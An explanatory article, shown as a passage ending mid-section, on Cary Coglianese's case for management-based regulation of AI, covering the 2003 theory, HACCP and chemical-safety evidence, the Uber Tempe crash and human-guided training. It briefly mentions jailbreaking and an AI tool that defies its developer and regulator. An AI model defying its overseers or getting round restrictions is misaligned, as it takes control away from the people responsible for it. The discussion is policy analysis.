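# Cary Coglianese's case for management-based regulation of artificial intelligence

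## The 2003 theory and the record of such rules in food, chemicals and pollution

Under management-based regulation, governments require firms to analyse the risks they create, plan how to control those risks and, in most versions, carry out the plan and check that it works. Firms choose the controls themselves. Food processors, chemical plants and pipeline operators have worked under such rules for decades. Since 2023 the American legal scholar Cary Coglianese, writing largely with the computer scientist Colton Crum, has argued that governments should regulate artificial intelligence mainly in this way, with outside checks on the firms. He argues that they should rely less on fixed rules about how AI systems are designed or what results they must reach.

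That argument applies a theory that Coglianese and David Lazer published in 2003, so its strength depends largely on whether the theory is sound and how the older rules turned out. Coglianese is a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, where he directs the Penn Program on Regulation. Lazer studies regulation and how governments learn from one another's rules. Both worked at Harvard's Kennedy School when they wrote the paper, and Lazer later moved to Northeastern University.

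### Three stages, three types of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, start from a simple picture of a firm. It plans, it acts, and its actions have outputs, some of which it sells and some of which (pollution, injuries, food poisoning) land on other people. A regulator can intervene at any of these stages, and the stage gives the type of rule:

- Technology-based regulation applies at the acting stage and prescribes particular equipment, designs or methods.
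- Performance-based regulation applies to the output. It sets a result to reach or avoid and leaves the means open.
- Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. The firm has to study its own risks and write its own internal rules for controlling them.

To reduce illness from meat, a government could order every plant to install a certain kind of chiller, cap the amount of *Salmonella* in the finished product, or require each plant to work out where its own process might let contamination in and what to do about it. For most of the twentieth century, the US Department of Agriculture used a cruder method, nicknamed "poke and sniff", in which inspectors looked at carcasses and smelled them. This does little against microbes. In 1996 the department required meat and poultry plants to adopt a planning system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. The Food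 and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most other food, had imposed the same system on seafood the year before. Its *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point* (2001) extended the system to fruit and vegetable juice, citing food hazards linked to juice.

A plant under HACCP first draws a flow chart of its process, lists what could go wrong at each stage after the food arrives, and judges how likely each hazard is. Then it picks its critical control points, the steps at which it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. In a juice plant, the heating step would be an obvious candidate. The firm sets its own limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature, and states how and how often staff will check it. When a check fails, the firm must find and remove the cause, bring the step back under control, prevent a repeat, and keep the affected food off the market. It must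 also keep records of all this, which inspectors may read. The Department of Agriculture does not approve plans in advance, but it can later find a plan inadequate.

Chemical plants follow a similar routine. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote a rule on "process safety management", adopted in 1992. Firms that hold more than a set quantity of listed chemicals must analyse what could go wrong in each process, rank the processes by danger, write operating procedures for normal and emergency conditions, certify those procedures every year and audit compliance every three years. The Environmental Protection Agency added a parallel rule in 1996 to protect people outside the plants.

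Under Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act, firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace where the chemicals go in their plants, write a plan for using less, and get a state-authorised planner to certify it. The act does not require them to carry out the plan, and the plans stay confidential.

### When such rules fit

Coglianese and Lazer point out that any of the three types of rule would work if finding the right rule and enforcing it cost nothing. A government could write an infinitely detailed technology rule, or tax every harm at exactly its social cost. In practice, a firm can usually learn how its own process produces harm at lower cost than the government can. But the firm has little reason to spend money on other people's safety or to reveal what it knows, so the regulator has to find a way to get at that knowledge.

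Which type of rule works best depends on two conditions. The first is how costly it is for the government to measure the harmful output or a good proxy for it. Carbon dioxide emissions are easy to measure because an agency can calculate them from the fuel a plant burns, without putting a detector on the chimney. The second is heterogeneity, meaning how much firms differ from one another at a given time and how fast their technology changes.

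Where outputs are easy to measure and firms are alike, the regulator can use either of the traditional types, but a performance standard will usually cost less overall because firms can look for the cheapest way to meet it. Where outputs are easy to measure but firms differ, performance-based regulation still works, while a single prescribed technology will suit some firms badly. Where firms are alike but outputs are hard to measure, a technology rule is the sensible choice because the government can identify one good method and check that everybody uses it. Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based regulation where an industry is varied and changing and the government cannot readily measure its harms, because the government cannot reliably check whether firms meet a performance standard and a uniform technology fits few of them.

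Food safety is close to a pure example. Laboratory tests take time, perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the results come back, and contamination can vary within a single lot. As for variety, the FDA observed in its juice rule that no two processors use the same incoming materials or the same technique, or work in identical facilities, and juice is a narrow corner of the food industry. Chemical accidents are worse still, since nobody has a test for safe handling and the event to avoid is rare to begin with. OSHA's rule covered more than 25,000 sites. (Variety and rapid change are also the features of AI on which Coglianese would later build.)

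Its authors say the framework holds "all other things being equal", and they allow that good management might beat the available technology even in a uniform industry. The framework shows only where the other types of rule do badly. Whether a planning rule does any better depends on whether the regulator can get firms to plan honestly and then act on what they find.

### The penalty model

Coglianese and Lazer treat that as a problem of incentives in which the firm makes two decisions. It first decides whether to plan, which costs *Cp*, knowing only its own expected payoff from carrying the plan out, *E(M)*. After planning, it learns the actual payoff, *M*, which may be negative, and decides whether to act. The government can set two penalties, *P1* for not planning and *P2* for planning and then not acting. Both are expected values, the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance that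 the firm incurs it.

A firm that cares only about money will plan if *E(M)* − *Cp* is greater than −*P1*, and will carry out the plan if *M* is greater than −*P2*. Setting the penalties *P1* and *P2* to zero shows what the firm would do without regulation, which gives four cases.

| Scenario | Is planning worth its cost to the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What government must enforce | Example |
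|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes: *E(M)* − *Cp* > 0 | Yes: *M* > 0 | Nothing | The EU's voluntary environmental management scheme |
| B | No: *E(M)* − *Cp* < 0 | Yes: *M* > 0 | Planning | Massachusetts toxics planning |
| C | Yes: *E(M)* − *Cp* > 0 | No: *M* < 0 | Carrying out the plan | Firms that look for savings and find costly ways to cut pollution |
| D | No: *E(M)* − *Cp* < 0 | No: *M* < 0 | Both | HACCP |

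Scenario B explains why a law like the one in Massachusetts can require only planning. Managers do not search for savings because the search costs more than they expect to gain. If the law makes them search, they will act on what they find because it is in their interest. Scenario D is probably the most common. Food fits this scenario because investigators can seldom trace an illness to a particular plant, so the plant does not bear the full cost of its carelessness.

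In Scenario C, a government threat meant to increase safety can discourage planning, as the paper shows with a numerical example. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a process that saves it $1 million, and otherwise expects to find nothing worth doing. *E(M)* is then $100,000, and the firm will plan unprompted if planning costs less than that. Now add a further 10% chance that planning reveals a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected payoff becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or minus $100,000, so the firm prefers not to plan. It also loses the chance to find the $1 million saving.

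To make the firm plan again, the government has to penalize it for not planning. Suppose planning costs $50,000. Planning now leaves the firm $150,000 worse off on average, so *P1* must exceed $150,000. Since *P1* is an expected value, a regulator that catches one non-planner in ten would need a fine of more than $1.5 million. To make the firm actually spend the $2 million, *P2* must exceed $2 million, or taking the penalty will be cheaper.

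Even with penalties of that size, a firm can write a plan that omits the expensive hazard. It then avoids *P1* because it has a plan, and *P2* because it follows the plan. Coglianese and Lazer recognized that firms may conclude they gain little by listing hazards that inspectors are unlikely to spot, especially costly ones. Those are the hazards for which the government wanted the firm's expertise. The result is usually called pro forma compliance, which means producing the required plans and documents without managing the risk. A regulator can counter it only by judging the quality of the analysis, which takes inspectors who understand the process nearly as well as the firm does.

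### What auditors found in the plants

The early years of HACCP were not encouraging on this point. Coglianese and Lazer drew on two reports by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. The first, from 2001, covered seafood. The FDA visited fish processors only once a year and usually examined a single product line. In about half the visits that line was not running, so the inspector read paperwork instead. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply with it.

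The Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors in every meat and poultry plant. They could check whether a plant followed its plan, the 2002 audit found, but lacked the training to judge the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their districts. The department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, slightly under 1% of the total, and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the hazard analysis was incomplete. Forty-seven plants are too few to give a reliable national rate, but it is striking that so many failed at the same step, because the rest of HACCP depends on the hazard analysis.

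### Did the harms fall?

Poor compliance does not settle whether the rules did any good, since firms break every kind of rule. Most of the outcomes reported in the 2003 paper improved. *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and the combined incidence of seven bacterial infections that US health authorities track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. In Massachusetts, about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects their planning had identified, although they were not required to. The state also reported that the use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% from 1990 to 1999.

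Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that none of these figures has a control group. The Department of Agriculture had set performance standards for *Salmonella* alongside HACCP, so the decline cannot be attributed to planning alone. Other New England states without comparable programmes also cut toxic emissions faster than the national average. The figure for chemical accidents is weaker still, because the 40% fall in the industry's damage claims is measured from 1987 to 1997, and OSHA adopted its rule only in 1992.

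Better evidence came from the states, 14 of which adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear, an environmental economist at Duke University, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those under such laws with the rest. Plants under the laws were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, and they cut their total releases by more, a difference of about 30% after controlling for other factors. After six years, however, they no longer showed a statistically significant improvement.

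Both numbers come from the summary of Bennear's work in the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), written by a US National Academies committee on which Coglianese sat. The committee thought the effect faded either because conditions had changed or because such rules can lose force with time. Scenario B suggests a more specific explanation: if a law makes firms search for savings but does not make them do anything costly, the gains should come early, as firms take up the cheap projects, and then run out. If that is right, the laws achieved all they could, and lasting improvement would also have required obliging firms to act. Bennear's comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

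A second study of state programmes, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, also relies on differences in when states adopted them, and adds an analysis of the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. It too reports effects on toxic releases, but it covers pollution-prevention programmes in general, so it provides less evidence about mandatory planning.

For food there is one evaluation of similar quality. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Minor and Parrett (2017) used records of illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008 in a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the regulated group with the change in a comparison group over the same years. They estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year, and that its benefits compare favourably with its costs.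 Juice is a small sector, and this is a small number beside the 76 million illnesses a year that unsafe food causes in the United States, by the estimate that Coglianese and Lazer cite. In this case a planning rule with an obligation to act reduced the harm itself, whereas the pollution studies measure only releases.

Seafood is the counterexample. A critical account in the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, whose author attended FDA meetings on the juice rule, argues that HACCP failed for products that people eat raw. Oysters go from the water to the plate without any step at which the processor could kill pathogens, and illnesses from oysters in the United States roughly doubled by 2011 despite the rule. That count cannot show what would have happened without HACCP, but a duty to plan still accomplishes little if the firm has no effective control to plan for.

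Regulators have continued to adopt management-based rules despite the mixed record. FDA's *FSMA Final Rulemaking for Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Hazard Analysis* required domestic and foreign food facilities to adopt a food safety plan, analyse their hazards and put preventive controls in place.

### Plans on paper

The National Academies committee advised regulators of pipelines, offshore drilling and similar industries, where the aim is to prevent rare catastrophes. It called management-based rules "macro-means" regulation because they prescribe a means, the management system, and aim it at overall risk. The effects of rules are hardest to measure in these industries, since a decade without an explosion may reflect good rules or good luck. Norway's offshore regulator estimates from a composite index that the likelihood of a major accident has fallen by about half over ten years,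 but there are too few accidents to confirm the estimate and no way to tell how much of any fall the rules caused. The committee knew of no study except Bennear's that could support a causal claim for this type of regulation.

The Transportation Research Board concluded that management-based rules suit complex risks that vary from site to site, provided that the regulator can judge and enforce the quality of a firm's management and the firm can manage those risks. If either ability is missing and cannot be created, the regulator should expect disappointing results. Coglianese and the committee's staff director, Thomas Menzies, repeated the point for a wider audience in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017).

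The case studies show what this involves for regulators. When Britain and Norway moved offshore safety to a management-based system, their agencies phased out inspectors who worked from checklists and hired engineers who could read a safety plan critically and propose improvements. The US pipeline regulator has done this only in part. For large gas transmission lines, its own auditors follow a 132-page manual under which they examine records, interview staff and judge how committed the operator is. For local gas networks, it depends on state inspectors of uneven skill and gives them an 11-page form with about 50 questions, mostly yes-or-no. One question is whether the written procedures contain a method for ranking risks, which an operator could pass with a method it never uses.

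Variety in an industry's technology is a reason to prefer management-based rules. More caution is needed when firms vary in size and competence, because small pipeline operators often lack people trained in risk analysis and say they would rather have clear instructions. The 2003 framework does not separate these two kinds of variety, and an industry can easily have both.

The committee also warned that planning can turn into "empty paperwork exercises", and noted that vigilance tends to decline over time under any type of rule. Its advice on penalties closely fits the 2003 model. Firms punished harshly for missing their own targets may set easier ones, and firms may plan less ambitiously if they fear their plans will be used against them in court. So a regulator cannot prevent pro forma compliance just by raising *P2*. It must also be able to recognise a poor plan, and Coglianese and Lazer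 had already conceded that the conditions that rule out other kinds of regulation also make it hard to define good management.

Coglianese's own claims for management-based regulation have varied in tone. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, he and Jennifer Nash, a colleague at Harvard, reviewed four empirical studies of management-based environmental programmes, some mandatory and some voluntary. They concluded that such programmes deserve more use, but that the results were unlikely to be "significant or reliable enough" to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2020), a chapter on environmental law, he and the political scientist Shana Starobin put more weight on the comparison with the alternatives, arguing that regulators turn to these rules for important problems that other types of rule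 often address poorly. This argument is easier to defend, because a planning rule with a modest and perhaps temporary effect can still be the best choice for an industry where nobody can write a good technology standard or measure the harm in time, though it can be a poor choice where either is possible.

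## The argument for AI, 2023 to 2025

In *Regulating Machine Learning*, Coglianese (2023) applied the reasoning of his paper with Lazer, published twenty years earlier, to AI. He argued that the technology's heterogeneity matters more to a regulator than its opacity and autonomy, which public worry tends to centre on. Hospitals use machine learning to find tumours, card companies to spot fraud, and political campaigns to place advertisements. The algorithms also differ in kind, their makers keep revising them, and even an unrevised one can perform differently when its data change.

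Much of the article is about who should regulate AI. Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, had just called for a dedicated AI agency. Coglianese thought no single agency could know enough about stock trading, medical devices and cars. He preferred to build up data-science skills at existing regulators, perhaps with a central body to advise them, and to fill gaps in regulation, such as social media. He called management-based regulation "an obvious option to consider", because the regulator would not need to match the firms' knowledge or measure every outcome. But he also called it "hardly a panacea", because the evidence on its long-term effects was unclear.

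*How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review in January 2024, is Coglianese's shortened version of the 2023 argument. It omits the discussion of agencies. According to the line under its title, management-based regulation "is needed", but the body of the text keeps the earlier, milder wording.

Crum, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Notre Dame, joined Coglianese for the next two works. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, a handbook chapter from January 2025, Coglianese and Crum (2025) discussed foundation models, which people can put to many different uses. They added a case against relying on disclosure or liability, and went further than the 2023 article by calling management-based regulation "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped to handle" the variety of such models.

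Coglianese and Crum introduced the leash metaphor in May 2025, in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They object to "guardrail", the word that American politicians most often use for AI rules, and apply it to any fixed rule, whether it prescribes a design, sets a result or bans a use. A highway guardrail is fixed, works unattended, and is built on the assumption that somebody knows where the road goes. They compare management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects the neighbours only while a person holds the other end. The firm's managers and engineers have to keep hold of the leash.

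The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the leash, because fixed rules also depend on people. A braking standard, for example, protects nobody unless somebody tests the brakes. The line between the categories also changed within a few months. The handbook chapter lists performance standards among the flexible strategies, while the leash paper classes required results as guardrails.

### Designs, uses and problems

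In the handbook chapter, Coglianese and Crum divide AI's variety into three kinds, using knives as an analogy. Design heterogeneity, like the difference between a scalpel and a hunting knife, covers differences in a model's architecture, data and training. They say training is so intricate that engineers cannot produce exactly the same model twice. Use heterogeneity is the range of jobs AI does, which arises because developers build many tools for one job each and also build single tools for many jobs. Problem heterogeneity is the range of harms that follows, such as a tool misreading a cancer scan or a language model inventing court cases. The danger also depends on the user, since an experienced lawyer should notice an invented case but a prisoner arguing without a lawyer probably will not.

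A standard-setter can often describe what a good single-purpose tool looks like. This is harder for a foundation model because its developer does not know many of the uses in advance, customers discover new ones, and anybody can change its behaviour by rewording a request. Some users do this deliberately to get round the developer's restrictions, which is called jailbreaking. So the uses and harms are still unsettled when the product goes on sale. Foundation models meet both of the 2003 framework's conditions for a planning rule, variety and harm that is hard to measure.

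The variety of AI's uses supports the case for management-based regulation better than the variety of its designs does. Relatively few firms build the largest general models, and they rely heavily on one architecture, the transformer. A regulator could learn these firms' methods more easily than OSHA could learn those of chemical plants. But the methods keep changing, and studying the developers would not reveal everything that customers will do with the models.

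### The case against the alternatives

Coglianese and Crum's main example of a bad prescriptive rule is a ban on racial variables, meant to prevent discrimination. A model can still learn to discriminate from other variables that correlate with race, such as postcodes, and the ban may even stop a developer from finding and correcting the fault. Coglianese and Crum also describe a similar problem at Amazon, which trained an experimental hiring tool on past applications, most of them from men, and dropped it after it recommended men disproportionately.

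The example is persuasive against rules about inputs but less so against guardrails in general, because the natural remedy for a hidden proxy is a performance standard that limits the gap in how the tool treats different groups. Rejecting that standard requires a separate objection, which Coglianese had made in 2023. Voluntary codes call for algorithms that are "fair", "safe" and "explainable", but a regulator can enforce such terms only after making them measurable, and people disagree about how fair or how safe is enough.

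Adequate performance standards are even harder to write for foundation models. In their handbook chapter, Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses one of these models to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. A performance test for that job is easy to write. Then the restaurant lets the same model answer customers' questions about allergens, where a mistake can kill, and the old test no longer covers the main danger. Coglianese and Crum argue that a regulator relying on performance standards has to specify every problem in advance, or the standards will be incomplete. They are right, but incomplete standards can still be useful. A regulator could require tests for a few severe and well-understood harms and use a management duty to address the others.

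Disclosure has related weaknesses. A government can require firms to tell people that they are dealing with AI, or to publish a system's results on standard tests, like the nutrition label on food. But firms may learn to score well on the tests without reducing the real problem, and the technical reports developers now publish are hard for ordinary customers to read.

Liability after harm avoids some of this, because a court does not have to know beforehand whether the fault will lie in the data, the design or the hardware. Coglianese and Crum accept that liability belongs in any overall scheme but doubt it is enough. It applies only once somebody is hurt. The victim may not know whether to sue the developer, the supplier of the data, the company that adapted the model or the person who used it. Proving the cause is hard, and a legal test based on what harm a reasonable person would have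 foreseen is hard to apply to a model whose behaviour surprises its makers. Very strict liability could also discourage useful products.

These are good reasons not to depend on liability alone, but they leave out liability's effect on planning rules. In the 2003 model, a firm that expects to pay for accidents gains more from carrying out its safety plan, so liability can make a planning rule easier to enforce. Liability can also make firms plan less ambitiously, as the National Academies committee warned.

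### Leashes with some guardrails

Coglianese and Crum allow exceptions where a risk is specific enough for a fixed rule. A regulator could reasonably expect an AI-assisted braking system in a car to pass the same performance test as any other braking system. A rule might also require a chatbot to respond to a request for instructions on self-harm with information about a crisis line. The handbook chapter extends the point to foundation models in narrow jobs, such as checking legal citations. Both papers state that governments can combine the strategies.

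Coglianese and Crum's argument better supports a mix of fixed rules and management-based regulation than the choice in the title *Leashes, not guardrails*. Fixed rules suit known dangers with a known remedy or a workable test. Management-based regulation covers the rest, and can also reveal new dangers that later deserve a fixed rule. Their stronger claim, that a leash "will always be needed" for the overall risks, holds despite their exceptions. But the exceptions raise the practical question of how many of AI's serious harms are already understood well enough for a fixed rule, which they answer only with examples.

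### What a firm would have to do

Under the rule Coglianese and Crum describe, a firm would document what its AI system is for and how people currently use it, state its goals, and search thoroughly for ways the system could fail or do harm. It would then choose controls, put them into practice, check whether they work, correct them and start again, a cycle that quality managers call plan-do-check-act. The rule could also require particular management practices, such as adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave.

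Under management-based regulation, a social media company would list the harms its platform could cause, including harm to users' mental health, and set up ways to detect them. Users would need a way to report problems after release. Coglianese and Crum point to a system for anonymously reporting pilots' dangerous behaviour to the US aviation regulator, and to a private register that already collects AI incidents. They suggest a central, mandatory system so that firms and regulators can see whether incidents share a technical cause. The company would also keep its records on data and training open to regulators, and perhaps to outside auditors.

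Much of this approach resembles HACCP, the food-safety system, applied to an AI model instead of a food production line. The evidence that management-based regulation reduces harm also comes from older industries. "Leashes, Not Guardrails" cites Bennear's study of toxic releases and Minor and Parrett's study of juice, but neither can show how well a developer would identify the hazards of a product with no fixed use.

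### Which systems, and how strict

In the 2003 paper, the most important design choice was whether to require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. For AI, Coglianese and Crum assume both. The penalty model supports this assumption, since Coglianese noted in 2023 that firms lack enough incentive to look for problems and fix them, especially when the solutions are expensive. Much of AI safety probably does not save firms money, so a law that requires only planning, like the one in Massachusetts, would not be enough.

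The regulator must next decide which systems to cover. OSHA could list chemicals and set a quantity for each, but AI has no such obvious unit, so Coglianese and Crum offer two rough tests. If a human doing the same task would need regulating, then the AI system presumably does too. If not, the regulator should ask what is the worst the AI could cause. A film recommender may lead customers to cancel their subscriptions, while a robot that delivers pizza could hit somebody. The regulator should consider risks from gathering data and training as well as from use, and compare the system's mistakes with those that people already make.

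These tests work well for single-purpose tools. A foundation model's worst case depends on uses that nobody has thought of yet, so the second test will tend to cover every capable general model. That may be the right result, but the test then does little to distinguish between them.

Coverage also affects competition. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) objects that management-based regulation of AI may lead to monopoly or oligopoly, and claims that this has already happened in most American industries. That claim is sweeping, and industries become concentrated for many other reasons. Still, such regulation could plausibly increase concentration, because a risk-management department costs a small firm proportionately more than a large one. Small pipeline operators have made a similar complaint. Lighter duties for less dangerous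 systems would help small firms, except those whose systems are dangerous.

Food regulators set duties that left firms wide latitude, and published non-binding guides with examples of hazards and responses. Coglianese and Crum would vary the scope and strictness of AI duties with the risk, much as a large dog needs a thicker leash. In their view, a general model needs duties that reflect its wider range of tasks. On this point they cite another of their papers, "On Leashing (and Unleashing) AI Innovation", as forthcoming. It does not seem to have been published by early December 2026, so the case for tailoring duties to general models still rests on the two 2025 papers.

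The metaphor leaves out a drawback of making duties specific. A firm can easily comply on paper with a rule that requires "appropriate testing". Naming the tests, their frequency and the staff who must run them makes the rule easier to enforce, but the rule then begins to resemble technology-based regulation and will become outdated in the same way.

To decide what to demand, the regulator would ask what the firm wants from the tool and whether training conveys that aim. Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss function, a formula that scores its errors, and the formula may capture the aim badly. A social media algorithm that maximises viewing time is doing what its formula rewards, whatever the company's published values. Coglianese and Crum distinguish three ways for goals to go wrong:

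- The firm has bad aims and the tool follows them, like a dog trained to bite.
- The firm and the regulator broadly agree, but the tool's objective misses what they want, like a badly trained dog.
- The tool defies both the firm and the regulator, like a dog that refuses its handler's orders.

A planning rule should work best when a tool is badly trained, because the firm itself wants to find the fault. A firm with bad aims can write an excellent plan for pursuing them, so a regulator would need bans, penalties or the power to reject the plan. If a tool defies its developer, a record of the intended goals is a poor guide to its behaviour. The comparison with a dog on a leash is least reassuring in this case, since a leash works only if the person holding it is stronger or quicker than the dog. The regulator then depends on adversarial testing, monitoring after release and the ability of the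 firm's engineers to detect the defiance.

### Approval and audit

Coglianese and Lazer left open in 2003 whether the government should approve a firm's plans before the firm acts on them. The record of HACCP in meat plants shows why the question is difficult. Without prior approval, many inadequate plans went into use, but inspectors needed years to review the plans and could hardly have approved them all in advance. The leash paper reserves approval for cases that call for stricter oversight. For instance, if a type of training data or model architecture is known to leak sensitive information, the regulator might require more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or its own approval of the plan followed by periodic reviews.

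Requiring approval of plans looks more practical for the largest AI developers than it was for food, because there are fewer of them. The regulator would still need officials who can judge the plans, and because developers revise their models often, it would have to decide which revisions need a new approval.

Coglianese and Crum insist that someone must audit firms, because otherwise compliance may become pro forma. They leave open whether the auditors should be officials or third parties. The handbook chapter adds that regulators could order emergency audits if they learn of a dangerous defect in some type of model. Among the older programmes, Massachusetts used state-authorised planners, and the Environmental Protection Agency experimented with private auditors, including engineers who worked for insurers. Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to find hazards that an auditor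 might overlook to keep the firm as a client.

Auditors need access as much as independence. Coglianese and Crum point out that an auditor cannot examine an algorithm if the firm discloses nothing about its training or operation. Model cards, which developers publish voluntarily, give basic facts such as the type of model and the data set, but some experts doubt that they contain enough to show responsible management. A useful rule would therefore have to specify what auditors may see. People inside the firm also have to keep watch, and the paper discusses two ways to involve them beyond audits: human-guided training and teams in which people and AI work on a task together.

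### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or third-party auditor reviewing Uber's plan might have recommended more night-time testing, and that this could have averted the crash.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 350 feet away. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the crash by braking within its limits. Uber had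 designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator instead. She was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Street lamps lit the road and the sensors detected Herzberg in time, so darkness does not seem to have been the main problem. Investigators quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". More night-time testing might have exposed this fault by chance, but a good hazard analysis would have included a direct check for it. People cross roads away from crossings every day, and an outside reviewer could reasonably have asked what the car would do.

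The same analysis would have covered what happens if the system fails while the operator is not looking. Uber had switched off the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, without fully replacing them. It had cameras on its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Less than five months earlier, as Fortune (2019) reported, it had cut the crew from two people to one, and the test unit had no formal safety plan. Several layers of protection were missing at once, and under a competent plan Uber would have had to justify each omission.

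Uber could have made its tests safer before the crash. Afterwards it restored the second operator, began to monitor operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available during tests. It also told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A reviewed plan could therefore have saved Herzberg's life in several ways, but only if the reviewer had pressed Uber on how it knew that its operators were watching. Without that question, a plan that named the operator as the safeguard would have looked complete.

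The board found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and Arizona's weak oversight contributed. It recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and that a group of experts evaluate the plan before the state grants a permit. In Coglianese's terms, this is management-based regulation with prior approval, which is stricter than the version HACCP imposed on food.

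Fixed rules might also have worked in Tempe. A state could have banned test cars without working emergency braking, or required each system to stop for a test dummy crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The second rule is close to Coglianese and Crum's exception for AI-assisted brakes. The crash is good evidence for reviewing safety plans, but because a self-driving car has one job and familiar dangers, the crash is weak evidence that other rules cannot work for AI.

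## Human guidance in model training, from 2024

A duty to plan does not specify what a firm's engineers should do while they build a model. Coglianese and Crum (2024) addressed this question in *Taking Training Seriously*, published the year before the leash paper. Programmers wrote the rules of older software by hand, but a machine-learning model derives its rules from data, and people often cannot tell afterwards what it has learned. They conclude that training is "arguably the only time" when people can shape what a model learns. They therefore argue that firms whose AI could endanger safety or rights should guide training with experts' judgement or attention rather than rely on data alone, an approach they call human-guided training.

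"The only time" is slightly too strong, since a firm that finds a fault in testing can retrain the model, but it has to find the fault first. In the leash paper, Coglianese and Crum imagine a model that is meant to look for abnormalities in chest X-rays but classifies the scans by the timestamp in the corner instead of the patient's lungs. If a hospital scans its sickest patients at night, the timestamp predicts disease there. The model then does well in training and on any test that uses the same hospital's scans, but fails at a hospital with different routines.

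A developer who knew about the timestamp could crop it out. Guidance is more useful against shortcuts nobody has noticed. Radiologists look at the lungs, so a model trained to focus on the same area should ignore the timestamp even if nobody has flagged it.

### Blurring, architecture and loss

Coglianese and Crum describe three techniques, all of which can use saliency maps. A saliency map is an overlay that indicates how much each part of an image matters to a decision. Researchers make human maps by tracking people's eyes or asking them to mark the important regions. A model's map is an estimate of which regions its answer depended on.

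The simplest technique alters the training data. Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka (2021), in *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning*, worked on iris scanners, which people try to fool with printed photographs or patterned contact lenses. They asked 150 people to judge whether images showed a normal eye and to highlight at least five regions that supported the answer. They kept the highlights from correct answers and blurred each image more where fewer annotators had marked it. The blur in a region is the maximum blur multiplied by (1 − *ρ*)⁴, where *ρ* is the share of annotators who marked that region. A region that everybody marked stays sharp, and one that half marked gets a sixteenth of the maximum. The model can then learn little from fine detail that people ignored. On the test images from a 2020 competition, its error rate was 16.37%, compared with 29.78% for the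 winning entry. The annotators were not experts, and they recognised genuine eyes only 56% of the time.

Another option is to change the model's architecture. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) introduces the global-and-local attention (GALA) block. An image model contains many feature detectors, each responding to some pattern wherever it occurs. One path through the block averages each detector's response over the whole image and calculates how much weight to give that detector. A parallel path calculates which locations matter. The block combines the two results in learned proportions and multiplies the detectors' responses by the combination, which strengthens some features in some places and weakens others.

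Linsley and colleagues collected 472,946 human maps through an online game in which 1,235 players painted the parts of a picture that best identified the object. On test images, a standard network's first guess was wrong 63.7% of the time. Adding GALA reduced this to 53.9%, and adding the players' maps as well reduced it to 49.3%, so GALA alone accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. Applying the maps to the standard network without GALA did not improve performance.

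The players' maps influenced training through the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. Changing the loss is also Coglianese and Crum's third technique, so their categories overlap. The loss ordinarily measures only classification mistakes, but a developer can add a penalty for when the model attends to the wrong places. This usually doesn't require rebuilding the model, so the technique is easier to apply to different models.

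### The CYBORG experiment

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021), in *CYBORG*, used a loss with two terms:

total loss = *α* × classification loss + (1 − *α*) × attention mismatch

The classification loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct label. The attention mismatch is the squared distance between the human map and the model's map. Boyd and colleagues set *α* at 0.5, which weights the two terms equally.

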